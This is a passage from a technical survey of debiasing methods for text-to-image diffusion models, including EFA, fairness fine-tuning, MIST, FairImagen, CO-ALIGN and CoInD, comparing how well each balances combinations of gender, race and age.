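For some occupations, additions to the prompt undid the correction. SelfDisc reduced the gender skew for mechanics to 0.09 with plain prompts, but it was 0.42 with additions, and for secretaries it rose from 0.38 to 0.76. Averaged over all occupations, though, SelfDisc did equally badly on both kinds of prompt, so the table doesn't support a general claim that additions make existing methods fail. FairQueue kept the genders even throughout, but many of its images lost the recognisable signs of the profession.

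CBC first uses a projection to remove the gender direction from the vectors of chosen words. As the image forms, it checks which gender the image leans toward and adds back part of the removed component for the other gender. With additions, it kept the gender split nearly even. Its images matched the prompts almost as well as the original model's did.

An association spread over several words is hard to remove, as a series of example images shows. For the assistant in the pink hat, removing the "woman" direction from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone did not change the assistant's gender. Removing it from a whole phrase, either "an assistant" or "a pink hat", produced a man. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it. Li and colleagues suggest that the "woman" direction also carries the meaning of "human", so removing too much of it removes the person.

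The additions can also bring in other attributes. Assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among grass and trees, perhaps because pink hats are rare in pictures of offices. The experiments measured only gender, so they do not show whether the hat also affected skin colour or age.

### Several people in one picture

Edits that apply one vector to the whole picture, such as embedding arithmetic, can make the people in it more alike. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* measures this effect with prompts for two to four people in 30 occupations, using 4,500 images per method and model. The mix within each picture is scored by the entropy over eight combinations of gender and race, from 0 if everyone belongs to the same combination to 1 if everyone belongs to a different one.

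The other columns below show how far the totals over all pictures are from equal shares, in percentage points. For race, they give the distance for the group furthest from its 25% target.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev, mix | Race | Gender | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, mix | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 56 | 30 | 0.55 | 46 | 18 |
| Embedding arithmetic | 0.29 | 6 | 22 | 0.32 | 5 | 15 |
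| FairImagen | 0.53 | 56 | 29 | 0.54 | 29 | 15 |
| Spatially gated steering | 0.79 | 22 | 25 | 0.83 | 23 | 12 |

Embedding arithmetic had the best totals for race by far, and the least mixed pictures.

Spatially gated steering gives each person a separate vector. On FLUX.1-dev, the first four of 21 steps run normally. A small network then reads the self-attention maps and draws a mask around each person. The method assigns every person one of the eight combinations at random, and for the next six steps it runs the denoiser again for each of them. It combines the predictions as

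v = v_base + λ Σ_i (v_i − v_base) ⊙ M_i

where v_base is the ordinary velocity prediction, v_i the prediction with person i's vector, M_i that person's mask and λ the strength. The multiplication by M_i confines each change to one person.

If each person's combination were drawn independently at random, the mix would average about 0.85, so 0.79 and 0.83 are close to the best we can expect from random assignment. The totals improved much less. On FLUX.1-dev, the overall gender split moved only from about 80/20 to 75/25.

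People in 65 online sessions also compared the pictures. They judged the gated pictures more diverse than those from each of the other methods 88–90% of the time. They saw little difference in how well the pictures matched the prompts, except that the gated pictures matched far better than those from embedding arithmetic.

The method is less accurate with four or more people, especially when they partly hide one another. It would also diversify the people in a prompt like "four male doctors" against the user's wishes. Pictures of three people took 14.6 seconds to generate instead of 7.8.

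These scores can still miss a correlation across pictures. Suppose a generator's women were always White or Asian and its men always Black or Indian, with equal numbers in all four groups. If each picture of two people showed one woman and one man, the generator could get perfect scores for the mix, for race and for gender without ever producing a Black woman.

### Confining an edit to the person

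Spillover may be a fault of particular edits that a more careful edit can avoid. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "face of successful man with his house". In the paper's examples, UCE and an h-space method called Interpret Diffusion added Black and Indian men but also changed the houses, in some cases to run-down ones, so the edited images reproduced a correlation between race and wealth.

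Their alternative, Entanglement-Free Attention or EFA, adds the vectors for an attribute such as "female" to the cross-attention layers. A small network, AP, looks at each region of the forming image and decides how much attention the attribute should get there:

softmax([QKᵀ/√d, AP(z)]) [V, V_a]

z is the partly generated image, V holds the values for the prompt's words, and V_a holds the values for the attribute. The brackets join the two sets, so attention is split between the prompt's words and the attribute.

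To train AP for "female", Park and colleagues generate pictures of women, add noise and mark where the person is. When the prompt also specifies a woman, training penalises any extra attention to "female", since the picture needs no change. When the prompt specifies a man, AP has to help the denoiser reconstruct the woman within the marked area, and training penalises attention outside it. During generation, EFA picks an attribute at random with equal odds and needs no mask.

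The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 36 occupations, with prompts that also named a background, such as a hospital. Skew is the deviation ratio. Background similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the original and edited pictures, measured outside the person. An increase of 10 points means one-tenth the squared error. Concept Algebra+ is the researchers' variant of Concept Algebra that explicitly names the target attributes.

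| Method | Gender skew | Background similarity | Race skew | Background similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | – | 0.55 | – |
| UCE | 0.49 | 16.8 | 0.41 | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 19.3 | 0.37 | 16.5 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 14.0 | 0.23 | 13.7 |
| Concept Algebra+ | 0.02 | 15.1 | 0.12 | 14.2 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 29.7 | 0.06 | 28.6 |

Concept Algebra+ and EFA both nearly eliminated the gender skew, but EFA's squared error in the background was almost thirty times smaller. The gender score is evidently a poor guide to unintended changes elsewhere in the image. EFA also left pictures without people almost untouched. On 14,926 captions of such scenes, the FID between the original and edited images was 0.23 for EFA's gender edit, compared with 11.65 for UCE.

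EFA chooses the gender at random and keeps the background that the original model would have drawn, so gender and background become nearly independent. This works less well when the original model fails to draw a clear face, because EFA has trouble locating the features it should change.

There is much less evidence on whether a gender edit changes a person's other attributes. EFA's training restricts which parts of the picture it may change, but within those parts it can alter skin colour, age or hair along with gender. The pictures of women used for training come from Stable Diffusion and have its usual mix of ages and skin colours. Park and colleagues measured how similar the whole image remained, which covers details such as a doctor's coat or stethoscope, but they did not report whether the gender edit changed the shares of racial groups. They also trained a version on combinations of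 gender and race, but because it sets both attributes at once, it doesn't show whether editing gender alone changes race.

After EFA's gender edit, the share of lighter-skinned doctors in the invented example could stay at 60%, rise to 71% as it does under reweighting, or take some other value. Park and colleagues could check what happens in a real generator without making new images, by running the race classifier they already used on the pictures from their gender edit.

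## Editing combinations of attributes

A developer who wants to control combinations of attributes can target them directly, treating "Black woman" and "Asian man" as separate categories. With two genders and four racial groups, this means setting the shares of all eight combinations at once instead of correcting the gender and race distributions one after the other. Researchers have tried this by fine-tuning a generator on its own output, by editing cross-attention weights, and by editing the prompt's embedding. Fine-tuning has produced the best evidence that an edit can change the joint distribution.

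### Fine-tuning for eight groups

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Xudong Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with feedback on whole batches of images, because balance can only be measured across multiple images. At each training step, the model generates a batch for one prompt, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to belong to each group. The method then assigns each image a target group and adjusts the model to move the image toward that group.

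To pick the targets, the method draws one group at random from the target distribution for each of the N images. It pairs groups with images so that the images have to change as little as possible, which means finding the pairing σ that minimises

Σ_i ‖p_i − u_σ(i)‖

Here p_i lists the classifier's probabilities for image i, and each u has a 1 for one drawn group and 0 for the others. This is an optimal transport problem. Averaging over many draws shows how often each image ends up in each group. The most frequent group becomes the image's target y_i, and its frequency becomes the confidence c_i.

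Suppose the classifier rates four faces as 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% likely to be women, and the target is an even split. Each draw amounts to four coin flips. The face rated 60% counts as "woman" if the draw includes at least one woman, which happens in 15 of 16 cases. The face rated 30% does if the draw includes at least two (11 of 16), the face rated 20% if it includes at least three (5 of 16), and the face rated 10% if it includes four (1 of 16). The faces rated 60% and 30% therefore get the target "woman", with confidences of 94% and 69%, and the faces rated 20% and 10% get "man", with confidences of 69% and 94%.

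The alignment loss then penalises images that the classifier does not yet place in their target group:

L_align = −(1/N) Σ log p_i(y_i), summed over images with c_i ≥ C

For gender alone, the team used batches of 24 faces and a threshold C of 0.8. With these settings, fine-tuning pushes the ten faces closest to "woman" further toward "woman", pushes the ten closest to "man" further toward "man", and ignores the four in between. It does this even if all 24 faces are men's. Fine-tuning can therefore produce faces for a group that had none, and unlike pure reweighting, it can change the odds ratio. For gender and race together, the team used the same procedure with eight groups, batches of 32 and a threshold of 0.6.

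Two more losses limit how much the editing degrades the images. One keeps each image similar to what the original model produces from the same noise, and applies more strongly to images that already belong to their target group. The other keeps generated faces close to photographs of real faces.

Training also has to trace the loss back through about 20 denoising steps. The exact gradient multiplies the effects of successive steps, which makes it huge and erratic. In a trial, training with it brought no improvement after 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues instead treat the partly denoised image at each step as fixed and add up the steps' separate contributions with equal weight.

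The main version leaves the denoiser unchanged and trains small add-on matrices (LoRA) in the text encoder. Training other parts reduced gender bias about as much. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 means only one gender, the average bias fell from 0.67 to 0.23 with the text encoder, 0.22 with the denoiser and 0.24 with just five learned vectors placed before the prompt. But training the denoiser sometimes spoiled skin texture and produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and the lead author to the other.

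### The results for gender and race

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference in share between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. To help interpret the scores, the last two rows of this table are calculated from the formula and the paper's sample sizes.

| Fine-tuned for | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
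| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| All eight combinations | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| *Only one group appears* | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| *Perfectly even generator, by chance* | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Correcting gender alone barely changed the combined score, because most people in the images still belonged to one racial group. Correcting race alone made the gender skew slightly worse. Only training on the combinations brought the gender, race and combined scores near the level expected by chance. UCE can edit several concepts at once, but applying it to both attributes still left the combined score at 0.20.

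Results varied by occupation. The combined score for electrical and electronics repairers fell from 0.24 to 0.06. Cardiologists were already evenly split by gender, but their combined score fell from 0.19 to 0.06 because the racial groups became more even. The combined score for senators fell only from 0.24 to 0.15, and their race score stayed high at 0.33.

An average combined score of 0.06 is still compatible with a serious gap. A generator that never produced images of Indian women and divided its images equally among the other seven groups would have an expected combined score of 0.06 with 160 images per prompt. Its gender and race scores would be about 0.16 and 0.11, also close to the reported values. Nothing suggests that the fine-tuned model behaves this way, but ruling it out would require each of the eight groups' share of the images. The paper's charts for each occupation don't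 give these shares because they show gender and race separately.

The experiment with age came closest to a target for three attributes. Fine-tuning for gender and race had unintentionally reduced the share of people aged about 40 or over from 20.2% to 14.7%. The team then set a target of 25% older people within every combination of gender and race, because an overall target would have allowed the model to make all the white women young and all the Black men old. The overall share was 24.8%, and gender and race stayed as even as before. However, the paper reports only this overall share, not the share within each group, so it doesn't show whether each group reached 25%.

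The correction carried over less well to differently worded prompts. On 40 prompts from web captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the combined score fell only from 0.19 to 0.14. For "a beautiful painting of woman", which names none of the occupations used in training, the fine-tuned model generated more Asian women but no more Black or Indian women. Adding sports and other descriptions of people to the training prompts reduced bias for those kinds of prompts too, but seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

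Park and colleagues later measured how this fine-tuning affected images generated from 30,000 everyday captions. The version for gender and race changed them little, with an FID of 2.85 between the original and new images, compared with 39.04 for Interpret Diffusion.

### MIST and the end of the prompt

*MIST* edits the key and value matrices in cross-attention, as TIME and UCE do, but it uses only one vector from each prompt, the one for the marker that ends it. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so this vector can reflect the whole prompt. In the paper's examples, taking the vector from "a woman with lipstick" added lipstick to a generated woman and left the rest of her face almost unchanged. Taking it from "Asian male person with eyeglasses" changed gender, race and glasses together.

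For each combination l, the method computes the difference Δ_l between the end vector of a prompt that names the combination, such as "an older female lawyer", and that of "a lawyer". It then looks for a matrix W that minimises

‖W[Δ₁ … Δ_L]‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term shrinks the differences between the plain prompt and the L specific ones, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. With a single difference Δ, the solution gives, for any vector d,

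Wd = W_old d − W_oldΔ × (Δ·d) / (λ + ‖Δ‖²)

The edit does not change concepts whose vectors are at right angles to Δ, so MIST needs no list of concepts to preserve. Concepts that overlap with Δ still change. The edited model might also respond less to explicit requests such as "an older female lawyer", because that prompt differs from "a lawyer" by the same Δ that the edit shrinks. The paper's experiments do not address this possibility.

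To check how well the method protects other concepts, the researchers compared images of occupations that an edit didn't target, before and after the edit. For eight of nine occupations, MIST changed the pixels less than TIME, UCE and Concept Algebra did. But pixel differences don't show whether the mix of people changed. A small change to a face can alter its apparent gender, and a new background can change many pixels without affecting who appears.

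MIST's evidence for editing combinations of attributes is weaker than its evidence for editing gender alone. Before editing, Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed men with glasses in 88% of its pictures of CEOs, although nobody had requested that combination. MIST uses bar charts to compare the original and edited models on combinations such as gender with age or glasses, and reports even shares "in the majority of cases". It gives no average score and no comparison with other methods, and it shows combinations of three attributes only through example pictures.

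The experiment also uses CLIP both to decide when to stop training and to label the images in the final test. The formula contains no target shares, so the balance depends on when training stops, which is when CLIP's labels show an even mix in 200 images. A group that CLIP often mislabels could therefore look balanced in both checks even if it is not. The researchers advise caution about the results for gender and race because CLIP's race labels are biased.

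### FairImagen and the cost of removing information

*FairImagen* works on the prompt's embedding and leaves the generator unchanged. It starts from a small set of prompts with known attributes, such as "an Asian man holding a phone". From their embeddings it computes a projection P that keeps as much of the general variation as possible while removing differences between groups:

minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

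Σ describes how the embeddings vary, and the rows of B represent the groups. The researchers tried three ways of handling gender and race together. Stacking lists the two genders and the racial groups as separate rows of B. The sequential method removes gender, then race. Cross, the method they chose, uses one row for each combination, such as "Asian woman".

The difference matters if the embedding for "Asian woman" contains something beyond the separate effects of "Asian" and "woman". With two genders and three racial groups, the averages for the separate groups differ along at most three directions (one for gender and two for race). The averages for the six combinations can differ along up to five, and only Cross removes the two extra directions, which contain what is specific to combinations.

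Projection alone tends to produce overly neutral faces, so FairImagen adds a random amount of a group's direction back to the embedding. In one example, a clean-shaven firefighter regained a beard.

In a comparison of the three versions, gender fairness was 0.43 with Cross, 0.23 with stacking and 0.11 with the sequential version. The scale runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares). Race fairness was about the same in all three. The main test used Stable Diffusion 3 and 100 occupations that had played no part in tuning, with these results:

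| Method | Gender | Race | Prompt match | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| FairImagen, gender only | 0.560 | – | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| FairImagen, race only | – | 0.389 | 0.760 | 0.536 |
| FairImagen, both | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.544 |
| Groups named in the prompt | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.747 | 0.574 |

Correcting both gender and race reduced prompt match by 4% and picture quality by 5%, and the racial distribution was less even than when the method corrected race alone. Backgrounds and styles also became less consistent. As with FairFlow, small samples may lower the fairness scores. A perfectly even generator would average only about 0.77 for gender and 0.70 for race if it were scored on 12 images per occupation.

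The method removes information about combinations, but these scores count gender and race separately. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* retests FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scores ten combinations of gender and race. FairImagen raised the fairness score only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52 with CLIP's labels and from 0.53 to 0.57 with FairFace's. Prompt match fell from 0.222 to 0.152, a much larger loss than in the original paper. The retest pools 200 occupations, so opposite skews can cancel out and the absolute scores are not comparable with those in the table.

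### CO-ALIGN and the relations between concepts

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) argue in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* that bias lies in the relations between concepts rather than in individual concepts. In CLIP's text encoder, for example, "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". They also argue that the text encoder and denoiser need correcting together. A denoiser learns to work with one encoder's vectors, so changing only the encoder gives the denoiser unfamiliar input and can produce pictures that show no nurse. Changing only the denoiser leaves the skewed vectors in place.

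The CO-ALIGN method builds a concept graph for each part of the model. The nodes are concepts, such as "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse". The weight A_ij of the link between two concepts measures their similarity. For the text encoder, A_ij is the cosine similarity of the concepts' average vectors.

The denoiser has no single vector for a concept, so the method computes a kind of fingerprint:

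1. Generate an image of the concept and score how well it matches with CLIP.
2. Measure how strongly this score depends on the weights of each attention head in the cross-attention layers.
3. Keep only the heads with unusually strong effects, at least two standard deviations above the average.
4. Compare the resulting patterns for two concepts by cosine similarity.

The desired graph places "nurse" equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse". CO-ALIGN trains toward this graph with a ranking loss, which compares the order of the links and not their exact weights. Ordinary ranks jump when two concepts swap places, which makes them unsuitable for gradient training, so the method uses smooth ranks:

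r_ij = (1/n) × [1 + Σ_k s((A_ik − A_ij)/τ)]

Here n is the number of concepts, s is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and τ = 0.05 controls its sharpness. If "female nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "nurse" and "male nurse" has 0.8, the lead of 0.1 adds s(2) = 0.88 to the male nurse's rank before the division by n. If the two are tied, each adds 0.5 to the other's rank. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and those in the desired graph:

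L_rank = (1/(|S|n)) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_j (r_ij − r*_ij)²

S contains the concepts to correct, here only "nurse". A second loss holds "male nurse" and "female nurse" in place, so that "nurse" moves instead. The method first trains the text encoder, which takes about five minutes, and then the denoiser's cross-attention weights, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 images for each of four occupations: nurse, doctor, firefighter and receptionist. The table gives the average fairness discrepancy, where 0 means equal shares.

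| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID (gender / age / race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 / 120.1 / 120.1 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 / 161.5 / 161.5 |
| UCE | 0.412 | 0.579 | 0.207 | 132.6 / 122.9 / 110.9 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 / 99.2 / 119.9 |
| CO-ALIGN | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 98.9 / 97.4 / 101.5 |

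These results are excellent for single attributes. A discrepancy of 0.032 for gender is a split of about 52/48, close to what chance alone would produce with 500 images. The split for race, where DiffLens did poorly, was nearly as even. According to a vision-language model's classifications, 88% fewer images failed to show the requested occupation than with the original model.

However, "joint" in this paper refers to editing the text encoder and denoiser together, not to the joint distribution of attributes. The test measures gender, age and race separately, so the results would look the same if every female nurse were young and every male nurse old. CO-ALIGN's FID also differs between the three attributes, which suggests three separate edits. If so, the test also doesn't show that a single model can balance all three attributes at once. The graph could include combinations such as "older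 Asian male nurse", but Mansi and colleagues report no test of this.

The case for editing both the text encoder and the denoiser is plausible but incomplete. In example pictures, editing the text encoder makes images unrecognisable until the denoiser is edited too. A chart also shows that several older methods that edit only one part produce more off-target images. But when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder alone, their measure of prompt match stayed at 0.39. Encoder-only edits evidently do not always break the connection to the denoiser, at least by that measure.

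Other papers also use the language of combinations when they total each attribute separately. A table on "intersectional biases" in *RespoDiff* has one column for gender and another for race. *HoloFair* (2026) trains a generator with a reward that adds up separate scores for each attribute. The invented generator with even shares but a strong correlation (10, 40, 40 and 10) would already satisfy such a reward, so training would not push it to change.

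### What an edit of combinations requires

Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Shen and colleagues had eight combinations of gender and race, and 16 after adding two age groups. With batches of 40 images, that left an average of 2.5 images per combination. One version of *EquiSteer* covers two genders, five racial groups, three age groups and three body types, or 90 combinations. A batch of 40 cannot contain them all, and measuring their shares would take far more images than most audits generate.

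Steering each attribute separately avoids the long list of combinations. Those four attributes have only 13 values in total, and an independent random choice for each would cover all 90 combinations. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* similarly simplifies its target by multiplying the targets for the separate attributes. Separate steering works only if independence is the right goal, which it often isn't for cultural attributes, and if the edits for "woman" and "Indian" together reliably produce an Indian woman.

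A method that trains on a classifier's output can correct only the groups that the classifier recognises. Shen and colleagues merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one class because their classifiers confused them. A model could meet the target for this class with White people alone. Shen and colleagues also warn that using a face classifier to define groups may marginalise people with atypical features.

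The generator must also be able to depict each group. MIST and CO-ALIGN take their reference from phrases such as "male nurse", so they depend on how the original model responds to them. Fine-tuning with a classifier can move the model further from its original behavior, but the result for senators shows that this also has limits.

The four main methods also differ in how far their tests reach:

| Method | What the test scores | Occupations in the test | Generator |
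|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness fine-tuning | Eight combinations | 50 not used in training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| MIST | Several combinations, in charts | Occupations the method edited | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| FairImagen | Gender and race separately | 100 not used in tuning | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| CO-ALIGN | Gender, age and race separately | Four, with no separate test on others | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

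The best result for combinations comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that is now several generations old. Fine-tuning the text encoder doesn't depend on the denoiser's design, so it might work on newer models, but these often use several encoders or much larger ones. MIST and CO-ALIGN rely on separate cross-attention layers. Mansi and colleagues say that extending their graph to transformer-based denoisers would require a new way to extract it.

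Older edits have to be adapted to work on such models. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* adapted three methods to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The first attempt at adapting one of them added the same change to every layer and produced incoherent images for every prompt. Embedding arithmetic avoids this problem. Sambandham and Schön tested a version for combinations on FLUX.1-dev, with occupations that had not been used to compute its vectors. It made both gender and race more varied, but they too measured the two attributes separately.

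## Building independence into training and architecture

The edits described so far start from a generator that has already learned which attributes go together. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the training objective, the network's design or the training data so that attributes can vary independently. The most direct of these methods, *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), adds a penalty for dependence between attributes to the training loss. The penalty is meant to change the odds ratio but not the shares, so it targets the association that a gender edit can leave unchanged even when it alters the share of women.

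### Why ordinary training copies correlations

A generator trained on labelled pictures can learn what pictures look like for any set of labels, such as "smiling", "man", both or neither. Developers get this flexibility by randomly dropping labels during training. For "smiling" alone, the generator learns

p(x | smiling) = Σ_g p_train(g | smiling) × p(x | smiling, g)

where x is a picture and g a gender. The first factor is the gender mix among smiling people in the training data. If most of them are women, a perfectly trained generator will mostly draw women when the prompt mentions only a smile. Longer training would not help, because this is the distribution that minimises the ordinary loss.

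Gaudi and colleagues assume instead that attributes vary freely in the world, that each affects its own part of the picture, and that any correlation in the data comes from how people collected it. Given the picture, the attributes c₁ and c₂ should then be independent:

p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x)

This condition rules out very little for a clean picture, because both attributes are visible. A very noisy picture contains almost no information, so the condition reduces to p(c₁, c₂) = p(c₁) × p(c₂), the same independence as in the table of 100 doctors. A denoiser works at every noise level, so a penalty based on this condition can affect the joint distribution of the attributes.

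### The condition written with scores

The score of a picture is ∇ₓ log p(x), the change to the picture that raises its log-probability fastest. A denoiser already supplies it, because the score is roughly the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled. Let s(c₁, c₂) be the score when the label gives both attributes, s(c₁) the score when it gives only one, and s(∅) the score with no label. Bayes' rule turns each p(c | x) in the condition into p(x | c)p(c)/p(x). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and differentiating by x removes the terms that contain only labels. What remains is

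s(c₁, c₂) = s(c₁) + s(c₂) − s(∅)

or, rearranged,

s(c₁, c₂) − s(c₂) = s(c₁) − s(∅)

Adding "smiling" must change the prediction in the same way whether or not the label also includes "man". CoInD penalises departures from this rule:

L = L_score + λ E‖s(c₁, c₂) − s(c₁) − s(c₂) + s(∅)‖²

L_score is the ordinary denoising loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula comes from bounding the distance between the true distribution and a factorised one. This distance is at most the distance from the true distribution to the learned one plus the distance from the learned distribution to the factorised one. A difference between scores bounds each of these two distances.

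With more than two attributes, the method draws pairs of attributes at random to save computation. Three attributes can still be dependent when every pair is independent, as in the invented example of a generator that produced no older darker-skinned women.

The rule also suggests how a generator could draw a combination it has never seen. If the data contain smiling women, serious women and serious men, then

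s(smiling, man) = s(smiling, woman) + s(serious, man) − s(serious, woman)

Gaudi and colleagues worked this out for clusters of points in a plane. The formula put the missing cluster in the right place. Training normally and then adding the single-attribute scores produced points between two of the known clusters instead.

### Coloured digits under three conditions

The main experiment used handwritten digits in ten colours, which makes 100 combinations. In the first training set, all combinations were equally common. In the second, each digit appeared in its two usual colours about half the time and in the other eight the rest of the time. The third contained only the usual colours, so 81 combinations were missing.

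The researchers requested a combination either by giving both labels at once or by adding the scores for the separate labels. A classifier then checked the digit and the colour. For the third training set, the results cover only combinations missing from that set.

| Training data | Method | Dependence | Correct, both labels at once | Correct, separate scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | Standard | 0.16 | 99.98% | 98.15% |
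| | CoInD | 0.10 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Unequally common | Standard | 0.30 | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| | CoInD | 0.15 | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| Some missing | Standard | 2.75 | 33.14% | 7.40% |
| | CoInD | 1.17 | 68.82% | 52.38% |

The paper measures dependence as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sides of the independence condition, using the denoiser as the classifier. Zero means independence. The usual form of this divergence cannot exceed 1, so the paper must scale it differently, and only comparisons between the paper's values are meaningful.

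CoInD almost fully corrected the problems caused by unequal training data. When some attribute combinations were missing from the data, it helped a great deal but remained unreliable, generating some of the missing combinations correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never.

In a test resembling an open prompt, Gaudi and colleagues asked generators trained on the unequal data for a 4 without naming a colour, then measured the entropy of the colours produced. CoInD reached 2.63 bits and the standard model 1.71, out of a maximum of 3.32 for ten colours. By the paper's description, the colours of each digit in the training data had an entropy of 3.0 bits. Both generators therefore produced less varied colours than their data, and CoInD recovered only part of the variety that the standard model lost.

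In another test, digits and colours were independent in the data, but some values were more common than others. CoInD kept the uneven shares, as it should. If it worked ideally on gender and skin colour among the 100 doctors, it would change the counts from 42, 38, 18 and 2 to 48, 32, 12 and 8. The number of darker-skinned women would rise from 2 to 8, but women would still be only 20% of doctors.

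Independence training could therefore complement the simpler edits. Reweighting preserves the odds ratio, so if training first brought the ratio to 1, correcting gender and then skin colour would produce four groups of 25. None of the studies covered here tests the two methods together.

### Faces with one combination left out

CoInD performed much worse on photographs. Gaudi and colleagues trained generators on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, after removing all images of smiling men. They compared CoInD with a standard model and with LACE, which trains a separate model for each attribute and adds their scores.

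| Method | Smiling men, both labels at once | Smiling men, separate scores added | FID, separate scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 10.6% | 95.4 |
| LACE | – | 24.2% | 80.4 |
| CoInD | 8.6% | 8.8% | 43.8 |

CoInD's faces looked more like real smiling men than the alternatives' faces did, but with separate scores it produced the requested combination less often than either alternative. The paper nevertheless describes CoInD as better on both accuracy and FID. Faint smiles may explain some of the failures. When the researchers gave the smile more weight, CoInD's smiles became easier to detect and the men otherwise stayed the same, while the standard model added long hair and earrings along with the smile.

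They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same faces. With separate scores, accuracy rose from 14.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 49.2% with CoInD. For the plain prompt "Photo of a smiling male celebrity" it rose only from 56.6% to 58.6%, so a user who writes ordinary prompts would hardly notice the difference. Stable Diffusion had almost certainly seen smiling men in its original training, so this experiment doesn't test a combination the model had never seen.

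In a follow-up on synthetic data, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) removed blonde women from CelebA and trained on images of 64 by 64 pixels. CoInD raised the share of correct combinations from 41.3% to 85.4% and cut the dependence measure from 1.68 to 0.36. These results may be better than those for smiling men partly because hair colour covers more of a picture than a smile and is easier to recognise at low resolution.

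The researchers then generated 20,000 faces spread evenly over the four combinations and used them to train a classifier for blond hair. Its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for a classifier trained on the standard generator's faces and 73.3% for the best method trained on real photographs. Its overall accuracy was 84.1%, lower than that best method's 93.0%. Evidently, the synthetic faces were good enough to teach a classifier about the missing group, but made it less accurate on the others.

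### Separate parts for separate attributes

Training a separate model for each attribute, as LACE does, is the most thorough kind of separation, but the evidence for it conflicts. When some attribute combinations were missing from the training data, LACE beat the standard single model on coloured digits and simple 3D shapes. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026), however, reports that separate models combined less well in its tests than one model that received all the labels. CoInD beat LACE on both digits and shapes with a single network, so physical separation doesn't seem to be necessary.

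Other designs keep one generator and give attributes their own place inside it. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, insert a layer in the middle of the network that represents each known concept by two vectors, w⁺ for present and w⁻ for absent. The layer estimates the probability ĉ that the concept is present and passes on the mixture

w = ĉw⁺ + (1 − ĉ)w⁻

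A user adds a smile by setting that concept's value, ĉ, to 1. A separate vector represents everything not on the list of concepts, and a loss keeps this vector orthogonal to the known concepts.

That loss separates known concepts from unknown ones, but not known concepts from each other, so "female" and "lipstick" can stay entangled even if both are on the list. Control was also weak. Ismail and colleagues switched on a concept in generated faces that lacked it and counted how often it appeared. Their diffusion model succeeded 13.8% of the time with eight concepts and 12.6% with 40, compared with 7.2% and 5.1% for ordinary labels with guidance.

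*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan et al., 2025) adds such a layer to a trained generator and trains only that layer, which cut training time for a diffusion model from 240 to 29.5 GPU-hours. To reduce entanglement, the training changes one concept at random, generates the new picture and penalises any change in the other concepts' labels. Success in steering faces rose from 25.6% to 47.3%, but this score counts only whether the chosen concept appeared, not whether the others stayed fixed. A newer design, *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation*, runs the denoising through concept channels, so that control extends to every step.

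A mixture-of-experts model uses a gate to route its input among specialised sub-networks, called experts. In Wang and Specia's *MoESD* (2024), the experts are two small adapters on Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, one trained on pictures of women and one on pictures of men. The gate predicts from the encoded prompt which gender the generator would produce more often. If it predicts more men, the system gives the female expert 50% of the weight, the male expert 10% and the original layers 40%.

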